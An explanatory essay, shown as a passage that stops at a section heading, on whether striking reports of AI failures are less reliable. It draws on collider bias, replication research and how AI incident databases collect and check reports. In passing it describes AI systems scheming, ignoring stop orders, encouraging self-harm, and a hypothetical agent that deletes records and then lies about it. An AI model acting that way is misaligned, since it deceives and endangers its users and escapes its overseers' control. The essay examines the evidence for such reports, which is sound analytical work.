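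Confirming a story may also lead people to fake similar ones. If these hoaxes cut the likelihood ratio of a screenshot from 50 to 10, the next lawyer story would be about 9% likely to be true. That is still far higher than 0.5%, but enough hoaxes could cancel the increase.

The odds that a report is genuine may be rising. In the first month covered by *Scheming in the wild*, October to November 2025, 0.2% of the posts that passed an initial screening scored high enough to count as credible. In the last month, February to March 2026, 0.6% did. If these percentages roughly match the proportion of such posts that are genuine, further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would have raised the probability that a typical post was genuine to about 9% in the first month and 23% in the last. But the percentages come from an AI model's scores, not from investigations, and users may have become better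 at documenting what they saw.

Whether a collection shows a trade-off between strikingness and reliability depends partly on when someone rates it. A report's strikingness has to be rated as of the day of the event, but its reliability can change for years afterwards. A report that seemed implausible in 2024 may become believable in 2026, once investigators have confirmed three similar cases. A rater who updated the reliability scores would find more reports that were both striking and reliable than the original raters did, even if nobody had added any documents to the files.

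## How selection can create the trade-off

Striking claims tend to be less reliable even when a collector accepts every report, because they have lower prior odds. But choosing which reports to keep can also create Sagan's trade-off in a collection, even if the striking reports were no less reliable than the dull ones beforehand.

Suppose a newsletter editor receives 100 reports of AI failures. Half are striking, half have strong evidence, and the two traits are unrelated, so there are 25 reports of each combination. The editor publishes any report that is striking or has strong evidence, and rejects the 25 that are neither. All 25 of the ordinary reports in the newsletter have strong evidence, but only 25 of the 50 striking ones do. The correlation between the two traits (the phi coefficient) is 0 among the 100 reports received and −0.5 among the 75 published.

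Half of the striking reports had strong evidence both before and after the editor's selection, so the selection didn't make them less reliable. The published dull reports are more reliable only because the editor rejected the dull ones with weak evidence, which readers never see.

### McElreath's grant proposals

In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, the anthropologist Richard McElreath uses this effect to explain why the most newsworthy science so often seems the least trustworthy. It is enough that reviewers of papers or grant proposals care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness. They reject work that is weak in both respects, and since few proposals are outstanding in both, most of those accepted get in mainly on the strength of one. The pattern doesn't require popular topics to attract worse researchers, a possibility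 McElreath also raises.

McElreath's simulation gives 200 imaginary proposals a random score for each quality. The scores are independent and come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulation adds each proposal's two scores and selects the top 10% for funding. In the run printed in an online companion to *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, the correlation between the two scores among the 20 funded proposals is −0.77.

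Statisticians call this *collider bias* or Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in 1946. The term "collider" comes from diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Newsworthiness and trustworthiness both affect acceptance, so their arrows collide there. Anyone who looks only at accepted work can find a link between the two even if neither affects the other.

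Reviewers do seem to want work that is both plausible and surprising. In *The “scientific surprise” two-step* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes researchers who defend a result as just what established theory predicts, then publicise it as a surprise. He adds that grant applicants more or less have to argue that they can definitely do the work and that it will break new ground. This is one statistician's impression, not a survey, but authors probably wouldn't make both claims if they thought reviewers cared about only one.

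### The size of the effect

A short derivation gives the correlation for any level of strictness. Let x be a report's strikingness and y its reliability, both standard normal and independent of each other. The collector keeps the reports with the highest x + y. It helps to replace x and y with two other quantities:

s = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2

The first is the report's total score, rescaled, and the second is how far it leans towards strikingness rather than reliability. Both have a variance of 1, and they are independent. Keeping only the reports with s above some cut-off z has no effect on d, whose variance stays at 1. But it squeezes s, because the low values are gone and most of the remaining ones lie not far above the cut-off. The variance of s falls to

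v = 1 + zλ − λ²

where λ is the height of the normal curve at z divided by the share of reports accepted. Since x = (s + d)/√2 and y = (s − d)/√2, each of them now has a variance of (v + 1)/2, and their covariance is (v − 1)/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r = (v − 1)/(v + 1)

The squeezing always leaves v below 1, so r is always negative.

| Share accepted | z | λ | v | r |
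|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.363 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.169 | −0.71 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.097 | −0.82 |

The simulation's −0.77 is slightly stronger than the table's −0.71, a difference due to chance with only 20 proposals. Even a collector who accepts half of all proposals creates a fairly strong trade-off that wasn't there before selection.

The effect can also reverse a real relationship. McElreath (2017) posted code for a case in which a journal accepts the top 10% of 500 submissions. More rigorous submissions tend to be more innovative, with a correlation of 0.25. The same algebra gives an expected correlation of about −0.56 among the accepted papers. The correlation among submissions would have to reach +0.71 for the trade-off among accepted papers to disappear.

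However, this kind of selection explains only part of Sagan's remark. It can make the striking reports in a collection tend to be less reliable, but it can't produce a collection in which no report is both striking and reliable. The collector is surest to keep the reports that are both, which belong in the top right-hand corner of Hynek's diagram. Only 2.5% of all reports are at least one standard deviation above average on both qualities, but they make up a quarter of the top 10%.

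Selection also doesn't make striking reports less reliable than the average submission. In the top 10%, reports with a strikingness of 3 have an average reliability of 0.22, far below the 1.38 of reports with a strikingness of 1 but still above 0, the average for all submissions. Single reports can fall below 0, as McElreath points out for newsworthy studies, but if strikingness and reliability were unrelated before selection, the average at any given level of strikingness cannot. If a collection's striking reports are less reliable on average than all submissions, there must be another cause, such as hoaxers favouring striking stories.

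### Other inclusion rules

A collector who still accepts 10% of submissions but chooses them by a different rule can get a very different result. The table below assumes that strikingness and reliability are unrelated before anyone selects or investigates reports. The averages are in standard deviations above the mean of all submissions.

| Inclusion rule | Correlation | Average strikingness | Average reliability |
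|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of the two | −0.71 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Exceptional on at least one | −0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate minimum for each | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Strikingness alone | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Strikingness alone, with more investigation of more striking events | +0.20 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

The first two rules create a trade-off because they accept weaker evidence when a report is more striking. With separate minimums, a report of an AI agent hiring a lawyer has to meet the same standard of evidence as one about a wrong refund, so the striking reports in the collection are as reliable as the rest. Both averages are only slightly lower than under the highest-total rule.

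Selecting on strikingness alone creates no trade-off either, but it fills the collection with striking reports, so a reader could easily conclude that most AI failures are bizarre. If striking reports were less reliable from the start, the collection could also be much less reliable than the submissions while showing only a mild trade-off. For example, if strikingness and reliability had a correlation of −0.5 among all submissions, the average reliability of the top 10% by strikingness would be 0.88 standard deviations below the average for all submissions. Yet the correlation within that top 10% would be only −0.23, because those reports vary less in strikingness than the submissions do.

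Most selectors give some weight to evidence. If strikingness counts three times as much as reliability in the total score, the correlation between the two in the top 10% is about −0.52.

Strict selection does no harm if it applies only to the evidence. According to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), stricter statistical thresholds for publication would raise the share of findings that hold up when other researchers repeat the study. This is because stricter thresholds favour studies with more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect.

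The last row of the table assumes that striking events attract more investigation, enough that each extra standard deviation of strikingness adds half a standard deviation of reliability. This makes the correlation positive. Something similar may happen in science. The simulations in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* assume that researchers mostly repeat the studies that interest them, roughly those in the top tenth by citations. But an investigation can also refute a report. If most striking reports were refuted when investigated, the extra attention would strengthen the trade-off.

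### Do interesting papers replicate less often?

Scientific publishing is a good place to look for the effect, because researchers sometimes repeat published studies to see which results hold up, or *replicate*. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers and found that 55% replicated.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, asked whether papers that fail to replicate are more interesting, using citations as a measure of interest. They took 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed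 replication acknowledged the failure.

Experts bet on which studies would replicate before the results were in, and they predicted well. Yet expert reviewers had accepted the doubtful studies. To explain this, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. This is the highest-total rule, since the more interesting a paper is, the less reliable it has to be to be accepted.

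The explanation fits, but the data can't confirm it because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had no information on rejected papers. They acknowledge that they could not test whether journals accepted papers for being interesting. A reader commenting on *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog about the study, pointed out that strange results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more citations, so the pattern might appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike. Another commenter suspected a second collider, because replicators might pick famous papers that they expect to fail. This is less of a concern here because the three replication projects drew on experimental papers from set journals and periods.

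The citation gap itself is in dispute. In the same blog post, Carol Ting and Gelman object to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single repeat was statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used a graded measure, which compared the size of the effect in the repeat with the original. By that measure too, papers that replicated perfectly had fewer citations than papers whose repeat found no effect, but the difference of 85 citations narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

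Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no sign that failed papers get more citations. Raff had three main complaints:

- The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. The mean was 438 and the variance 504,639.
- It pooled fields with very different citation habits.
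- It used 80 papers although the data contained 139, for reasons Raff could not work out.

The first two are weaker than they look, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used standard errors that allow for the extra variance and adjusted for which project each paper came from. According to their methods section, the 80 papers were those that experts had bet on, with 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. The full projects had 100, 18 and 21 papers, or 139 in total.

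Still, a finding that depends on such choices is fragile. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that their finding holds when they add the other psychology papers whose original results were significant, but that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant. Raff tried six combinations of model and data, and papers that failed to replicate were not cited more in any of them. A further model that estimated each field separately showed no link between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but showed more citations for reproducible papers in medicine and machine learning.

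Other findings are also mixed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports a citation advantage of about 30% for reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that their citations then fell by an average of 14%. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, however, had found no significant change.

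One problem with the citation studies is that citations are a poor measure of strikingness. Biologists may cite a model because they can run it themselves, which rewards reliability directly. The studies are therefore weak evidence for or against McElreath's effect in real journals. The mathematics shows what would happen if reviewers traded strikingness against reliability, but not how much they do.

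The citation finding also became more striking as it spread, partly because of its original wording. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations, and UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. Horizons, a research magazine, wrote that nonreplicable papers were cited over 150 times more often. The papers in Raff's larger set averaged 438 citations, so the actual gap was about a third of the average.

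### What newspapers choose

News coverage is closer to the problem of AI incidents, and one paper on it included the research that newspapers did not cover. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, started with 4,723 studies linking diseases to possible causes or markers, such as genes or smoking. Newspapers had covered 156 of them. The researchers checked whether each of the 156 held up by comparing it with a later meta-analysis, which pools all the studies on a question.

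Newspapers strongly preferred novelty. They covered 13.1% of initial studies, the first on their question, but only 2.4% of the follow-ups. They also ignored all 174 initial studies that had found no effect. Yet the novel findings they covered were less likely to be right:

| Studies in the news | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 18 | 35 | 34.0% |
| Follow-up | 58 | 45 | 56.3% |

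That is a trade-off, with a phi of about −0.21 between being first and being confirmed. Collider bias probably doesn't explain it, because first findings tend to be less reliable than later ones whether or not a newspaper covers them. Journalists who chose studies for novelty alone would reproduce a trade-off that already existed. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues don't report what share of the studies that newspapers ignored was confirmed, so we can't tell whether journalists also made the trade-off stronger.

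The preference for novelty depended on the topic. When a study concerned something readers could change, such as smoking or eating red meat, newspapers covered first findings and follow-ups at similar rates. For other topics, such as genes and brain scans, they covered first findings about eleven times as often as follow-ups.

Newspapers ran 234 articles on the 35 initial findings that later turned out wrong, but only four articles reported that one of these findings had failed. All four concerned one study's claim about a gene and depression, which had received 50 articles when it was new. A database built from such coverage would contain the original claims and hardly any of the refutations.

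In a much larger study, *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) also found that psychology papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate, but found no such link for citations. Times Higher Education quotes their explanation that the media often have an incentive to report counterintuitive and eye-catching results. But nobody had repeated most of the more than 14,000 papers. A machine learning model, trained on the text of 388 replicated studies, estimated how likely each paper was to replicate. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that the training data contained duplicates and that the model's scores also varied with language style. If journalists prefer papers written in a certain style and the model gives that style lower scores, the link with media attention could appear even if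 those papers are no less reliable.

### True but unrepresentative

A collection of reports can mislead even if every one is true. A true report is *unrepresentative* if the event it describes is nothing like what usually happens.

The essayist Gwern explains in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* how easily news can be unrepresentative. Littlewood's law, named after the mathematician John Littlewood, holds that a person can expect a one-in-a-million event about once a month, because somebody who notices one thing a second for eight hours a day notices a million things in 35 days. Billions of people experience enough such events that the media could report only extreme outliers and never print a falsehood. Gwern therefore recommends deep scepticism towards any selected anecdote presented as typical, and more attention to averages and trends.

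Suppose people have a billion conversations with chatbots every day, one in ten million goes bizarrely wrong, and each of those leaves a complete log. That makes 100 a day. If a newspaper prints five of them every morning, its confirmed share will be 100%. Its readers may still come to expect such behaviour from their own chatbot, even though the chance in any one conversation is one in ten million.

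Checking the reports more carefully would not help those readers, because every report would pass. They need to know how many conversations took place, including the uneventful ones that nobody reports. But one well-documented case, however rare, is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot can behave in a certain way.

There are also more such stories when people use chatbots more. If people had two billion conversations a day, the newspaper could choose its five from 200 bizarre conversations instead of 100. If it always picked the strangest, its stories would tend to get stranger, even though the chatbots were no more likely to go wrong than before.

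## How an AI failure enters a database, and how far it is checked

Incident databases hold only a fraction of AI failures, because each failure has to get past several people first. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route as a funnel with six filters:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
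3. Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report falls within the database's scope.

### From the harm to the news

Suppose a letting agency uses a program to screen applicants for a flat. The program rejects a nurse because it has mixed up her debts with a stranger's, and the agency tells her only that the flat has gone to someone else. She has no reason to suspect a mistake, so she doesn't report one. If she learns that she failed a check, she may blame a careless clerk. If she suspects the software and asks for her score, the agency may already have deleted it. Even if she gets the score, she still has to interest a journalist in a story about a credit check, and someone who collects AI incidents has to come across the article.

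If the program had also sent her an email saying that she deserved to sleep in a ditch, she would have noticed at once and probably wouldn't have blamed a clerk. She would have shown the email to her friends, one of them would have posted it, and a journalist might have called her. The wrong credit check, which caused most of the harm, would then have entered the database because the email had drawn attention to her case.

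Small advantages at each filter multiply. If a dull failure has a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters, only 1.6% of dull failures reach the database. If a striking failure has an 80% chance each time, 26% of striking failures do. Striking failures are then about 17 times as likely to reach the database, although they are only 1.6 times as likely to pass any one filter.

Mengesha and colleagues name several biases that compound in this way. Some harms are more visible or easier to detect than others. Some people have reasons to disclose a failure and others to hide it. The media prefer certain stories, places and languages, and some victims are better able to make themselves heard.

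Their examples of likely entries are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and leads the company to issue a statement, and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that emerge through lawsuits have a moderate chance of being entered, as do incidents that turn up in academic surveys. Their example of an unlikely entry is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to fight it, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody names the problem.

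An incident is more likely to enter a database if it is novel, dramatic and obviously linked to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has money. This process therefore selects for newsworthiness more than for strikingness, and it doesn't always favour weak evidence. For example, the regulator's investigation makes the fatal crash both more newsworthy and far better documented than most incidents.

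Companies often know about a failure before anyone else, but they seldom report it to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings, though they may have admitted others elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a letter to customers.

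Compulsory reporting brings in much duller events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 crashes involving automated driving systems that companies had reported to the US road safety regulator for 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. Some crashes may appear more than once, but the count is still large compared with the 1,460 incidents of every kind that the AI Incident Database held in mid-2026.

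### The AI Incident Database

The first compilers of the AI Incident Database ran keyword searches on Google and opened promising links from the first three pages of results. They left out anything hypothetical or academic. They acknowledged that an incident had to be notorious enough to get press coverage, so the collection represents "public incidents".

The database now relies on submissions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of 40 each. Most contributors seem to submit what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. The reading habits of about a hundred people therefore strongly influence what the database contains.

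Human editors then decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, dated 1 October 2026. An editor must confirm that there is a specific event, that an AI system can be identified, that the system helped cause the harm, that there was real harm or a credible near miss, and that the evidence is adequate.

Editors judge cause with a *but-for test*, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker stopped it by cutting the power, but usually doesn't if the robot detected its own odd movement and shut down.

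The evidence for an entry is adequate if at least one source supports the essential event and the editor can express any doubt without speculating. Editors record what people have publicly alleged, without independently judging every factual claim, and choose wording that matches the support for it. They use "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit and keep it if the case settles without an admission of wrongdoing. They state a court's formal finding plainly. If later reporting undermines the basis of an entry, editors should revise, reclassify or remove it.

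An entry that reports an allegation can be accurate even if the event never happened. "A chatbot allegedly told a customer to drink bleach" is true as long as somebody made the allegation. A researcher who drops the "allegedly" when copying entries into a spreadsheet records allegations as facts.

The requirement for harm keeps out many striking events. One of the AI Incident Database's examples of a non-incident is a headline about small changes to street signs that completely fool machine learning programs. It does not qualify because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to presume that a failure confined to testing is not an incident. An invented court case in a lawyer's private draft is normally not an incident, but it becomes one when the lawyer files the draft.

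These rules suit a record of harm much better than a record of what AI systems can do, because they leave out well-documented laboratory results, which can be both striking and reliable. Omitting those results removes some of the cases that belong in the striking and reliable corner of Hynek's diagram, which Sagan said was empty.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD monitor uses software for much of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the data come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD draws on reputable international outlets and acknowledges that it captures only some of what happens.

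The choice of outlets is the main safeguard against false reports. A language model can judge whether an article describes harm from an AI system, but if a newspaper confidently reports an event that never happened, the article may contain no sign of the error.

Before November 2024, the OECD's method defined an incident as an "unexpected or unintended event", according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. An incident didn't have to be striking, because a dull software bug could qualify as unintended. The current definition drops that phrase and defines an incident by whether the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to certain kinds of harm.

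Two features of the software make the monitor's counts hard to interpret. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event published more than four days apart can become separate entries. It also includes articles that discuss a pattern or combine many cases, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives.

AIAAIC started as a private project to understand the risks that AI poses to reputations, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It now describes its repository as covering incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation. "Relating to" is looser than a but-for test. Public attention can also help to bring a case within scope, because a controversy exists only when people are arguing about something.

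Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, runs a newer collection, the *Agent Incident Registry*, with stricter rules for sources. Each record needs a source that the staff can retrieve and that contains a sentence confirming what happened. They quarantine anything they cannot verify instead of counting it. They also separate cases in which someone suffered real consequences from those in which a researcher demonstrated a weakness.

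That rule keeps out untraceable rumours, but a confirming sentence may show only that the source made the claim. Testing Sagan's remark requires *verification*, which here means checking a report against evidence that does not come from the person reporting. A researcher's own write-up could satisfy the registry's rule without this check.

### Where strikingness can make up for weak evidence

The AI Incident Database's five questions set separate minimums, so they do not by themselves create a trade-off between how striking an event is and how well it is documented. Even a spectacular event must meet the minimum for evidence, and even a well-documented one must involve harm. The weakness is that a single source can be enough. Atherton and McGregor even allow an entry to be based on a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

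As written, this exception applies equally to dull and astonishing posts, but a volunteer is unlikely to submit an unsupported post about a wrong refund and might well submit one about an agent that emptied its owner's bank account. The volunteer would then be accepting weaker evidence for the more striking post before an editor reviews it.

A news editor might likewise print a thinly sourced story about a rogue robot but ask for documents before running one about the nurse's credit check. That decision would affect what the OECD monitor records, because its software draws only on published news. Requiring reputable outlets sets a minimum standard, but an outlet may still check some stories more strictly than others.

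AIAAIC's scope seems the most open to striking but unreliable reports, because it includes controversies. A forged screenshot of a chatbot plotting against its users could start a genuine controversy, which a forged screenshot of a wrong refund would not. How often such forgeries enter the database depends on what AIAAIC's editors ask for before they admit a case.

Judging by the databases' stated rules, any trade-off between how striking a report is and how reliable it is probably comes mostly from journalists and volunteers. Tightening the editors' rules would therefore do little to reduce it, except where the new rules excluded reports that had been accepted only because they were exciting.

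### What checking can establish

A single report usually makes several claims, and the evidence for them can differ greatly. It may claim that an event happened, that AI caused it, and that it should be interpreted as, for example, deliberate deception.

On 15 August 2023 Snapchat's built-in chatbot, My AI, posted a two-tone image to the app's Stories feature. Some users took it for a photograph of their own wall or ceiling, and several expressed horror. Allmendinger and colleagues use the case as an example. Nobody disputes that the image appeared, because many people saw it and Snap, the company behind the app, confirmed it. Snap blamed a software glitch, which leaves some doubt about whether the AI model or the ordinary software around it went wrong. The report was interesting because of the frightening idea that a chatbot was taking pictures inside people's homes, and that idea was apparently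 mistaken.

#### Did AI cause it?

It can be hard to establish that AI caused an event, even when the event certainly happened. In December 2018, 24 workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey went to hospital after an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent. Allmendinger and colleagues count this as an AI incident, and an official investigation confirmed the machine's role. But an automated machine need not use AI, and the record does not identify this one's manufacturer. The evidence that AI failed is therefore weaker than the very strong evidence that an industrial accident happened.

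A report about an image or recording may count as an AI incident only if AI made the image or recording. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that something is AI-generated.

The but-for test also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which is sometimes easy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. They would presumably have stayed away without the alert, so the system meets the test, although the lack of a human check before the armed response also contributed. The test is much harder to apply when somebody dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, because even messages that record exactly what the chatbot wrote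 cannot show what the person would have done without it.

Coders who read the same reports often disagree about causes. Two members of Jiao's team independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 on the category of harm and slightly lower, 0.67, on the failure behind it. Both figures are below the 0.80 that researchers usually want before drawing firm conclusions.

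#### Was it deception?

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records and then tells its user that the records were never there. The logs can show that the agent issued the command and that its later statement was false, but they may not show whether it was trying to mislead anyone. After a long session, it might have lost track of what it had done and said something that merely sounded plausible.

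An investigator could rerun the task many times, varying whether the earlier command is still in the text available to the agent and whether the user can easily restore the files. If the agent gave false answers mainly when it had the command in front of it and the loss was permanent, deception would be a better explanation than confusion. Few people who report incidents can run such tests, and the provider may have changed the model by the time they try.

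The uncertainties in a report multiply. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the records disappeared, an 80% chance that, if they did, the agent deleted them, and a 20% chance that, if it did, what it then said was a lie rather than a mistake. The probability that the agent deleted the records is then 76%, but the probability that it also lied about it, which a headline would probably focus on, is only about 15%.

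Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculative motives out of an entry's description. This is sensible, but it may leave the entry far less striking than the articles attached to it. Someone testing Sagan's remark has to rate strikingness and reliability for the same claim. If a rater judges strikingness by a headline about a lying agent, but reliability by the evidence that the files disappeared, the report will count as both striking and reliable even though nobody has shown that the agent lied. The opposite mistake is to judge dull reports by whether the event happened and striking ones by whether the interpretation is right. That would produce a trade-off between strikingness and reliability even if the evidence for the events were equally good.

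### Ranking the evidence

Atherton and McGregor rank sources by how well they can support an entry. They prefer primary public documents that directly establish the event, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Independent reports with clear sourcing rank second, followed by specialised or local sources with unique facts, and then first-hand social media posts. They advise editors to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace.

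This order works well for documenting allegations, but a lawsuit is much stronger proof that somebody made an allegation than that the allegation is true. The ranking below is for judging truth, so it sorts evidence by how hard it would be to produce if the claim were false. This ranking is a judgement, not an established scale.

| Evidence | That the event happened | That AI caused it | That the interpretation is right |
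|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs, checked by an outsider | Very strong | Usually strong | Partial |
| Court findings | Strong | Strong if the parties contested it | Strong only if the court examined it |
| Company admissions | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak if it suits the company |
| Shared chat links | Strong for the exchange itself | Strong for who wrote the words | Weak |
| Screenshots | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
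| Bare claims | Depends on the person | Often a guess | Often a guess |

Logs come first because they can record each step as it happens, including routine steps that nobody would think to invent. Their value depends on who kept them. A complete log that an outside investigator copied from the server is very hard to fake, but a few lines that an angry customer pasted into a post are little better than a screenshot. A company can also publish only the part that makes it look good.

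Court records vary just as much in reliability. A judge's finding after both sides have produced evidence is strong, but the complaint that opened the case contains only one side's account. Lying in court carries penalties, so a complaint is usually more reliable than an anonymous post, but it still needs proof. Allmendinger and colleagues coded harms alleged in lawsuits as reported, so their 9,001 incidents include some that no court has confirmed.

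A company's admission is most convincing when it hurts the company. Snap had little to gain by falsely confirming that its chatbot had posted a strange image. Its explanation that a glitch was responsible is weaker evidence, because a company would prefer users to believe that whether or not it was true. Atherton and McGregor note that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect it from blame.

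A shared chat link is hard for users to fake, but it may leave out some of the context. If the user had earlier told the chatbot, in its settings, to act like a frightened prisoner, someone who read only the conversation might think the chatbot's pleas for freedom were spontaneous. A screenshot can leave out the same instruction and is easier to doctor.

Evidence lower in the table is easier to produce and quicker to share. A user can post a screenshot within a minute of a strange reply, while a court may take years to reach a finding. Recent reports will therefore tend to have weaker evidence than old ones, whatever they describe. A database full of new kinds of failure could show a trade-off between strikingness and reliability partly because courts haven't yet ruled on the recent cases.

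### What the rules do to the counts

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They focused on US users who had sought support. For the AI Incident Database, they used a language model to pick out the matching entries and estimate how many cases of harm each described.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
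|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated cases of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold in a year.

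Two of the 12 entries for 2025 account for nearly all of the huge estimate. One is about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The other describes an assessment of several platforms' chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide and self-harm. Part of the estimate may therefore be a count of users in distress, when it should include only those to whom a chatbot responded badly.

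Of the other ten entries, six concern individual people, three report safety tests, and one covers a warning from the American Psychological Association. In a guide published after this count, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume against including failures that occur in testing and aggregate claims that nobody can trace to particular events. An editor who applied the guide strictly might keep only the six entries about individual people.

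Those six would give a cleaner count but a worse idea of the scale. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate from figures OpenAI published to estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2025. Even the top of the database's range, 110,025, is less than 3% of that.

The composite entries also complicate any test of the trade-off. A company's statistics about its own users may cover thousands of people, but in a table of entries they count the same as a single death. Such statistics are fairly reliable and not very dramatic, while a single death can lead the news for days.

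Mengesha and colleagues removed composite narratives and duplicates from the OECD's 77 entries and were left with three cases. Many of the entries concerned physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed. A death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can appear in the monitor many times, while the nurse's credit check would appear once at most. Lawsuits also produce documents, so the repeated cases are probably among the better supported. If many of them are also striking, counting entries instead of incidents could hide a trade-off between how striking an incident is and how well it is supported.

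Studies that pool the databases inherit these problems, and most of their material comes from the OECD monitor. It supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 child-related incidents (86%) that Jiao and colleagues studied and 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents (68%) that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled. Both teams removed duplicates, but Jiao and colleagues warn that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to group their records and told it to keep records separate when unsure. They reasoned that wrongly merging two records would erase an incident, whereas failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate. This is a reasonable choice, but it tends to make the counts too high.

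Jiao and colleagues add that their sources are mostly in English and favour acute, alarming events. Sexualised images of children, for example, are much more likely to become news than a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Sexualisation was the most common type of harm to individual children in their data, with 316 incidents, but they caution that this ranking reflects which harms become public. In 112 cases the reports had too little detail for them to assign any category of individual harm. The data include no child's own account, because every incident reached the researchers through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a company.

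Allmendinger and colleagues likewise say that their sources miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Their comparison with securities filings leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more of the incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet, Google's parent. They also caution that the language models they used to label incidents and filings may have mislabeled some.

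The OECD's own analysts treat the monitor as a record of news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the same data, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all detected AI-related events is stable. Most of the rise could therefore come from the growing amount of news about AI. The stable share does not show that AI systems are failing at a stable rate, though, because journalists may give failures the same proportion of their coverage however often AI systems fail.

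## What AI incident records show about the trade-off

None of the three databases records how surprising an incident was, so nobody can use them to test Sagan's remark directly. The closest thing to a test is a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who searched the social network X for AI scheming and graded striking reports by how well the evidence supported them. They counted scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, and similar behaviour such as openly ignoring an order to stop.

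### Scheming reports on X

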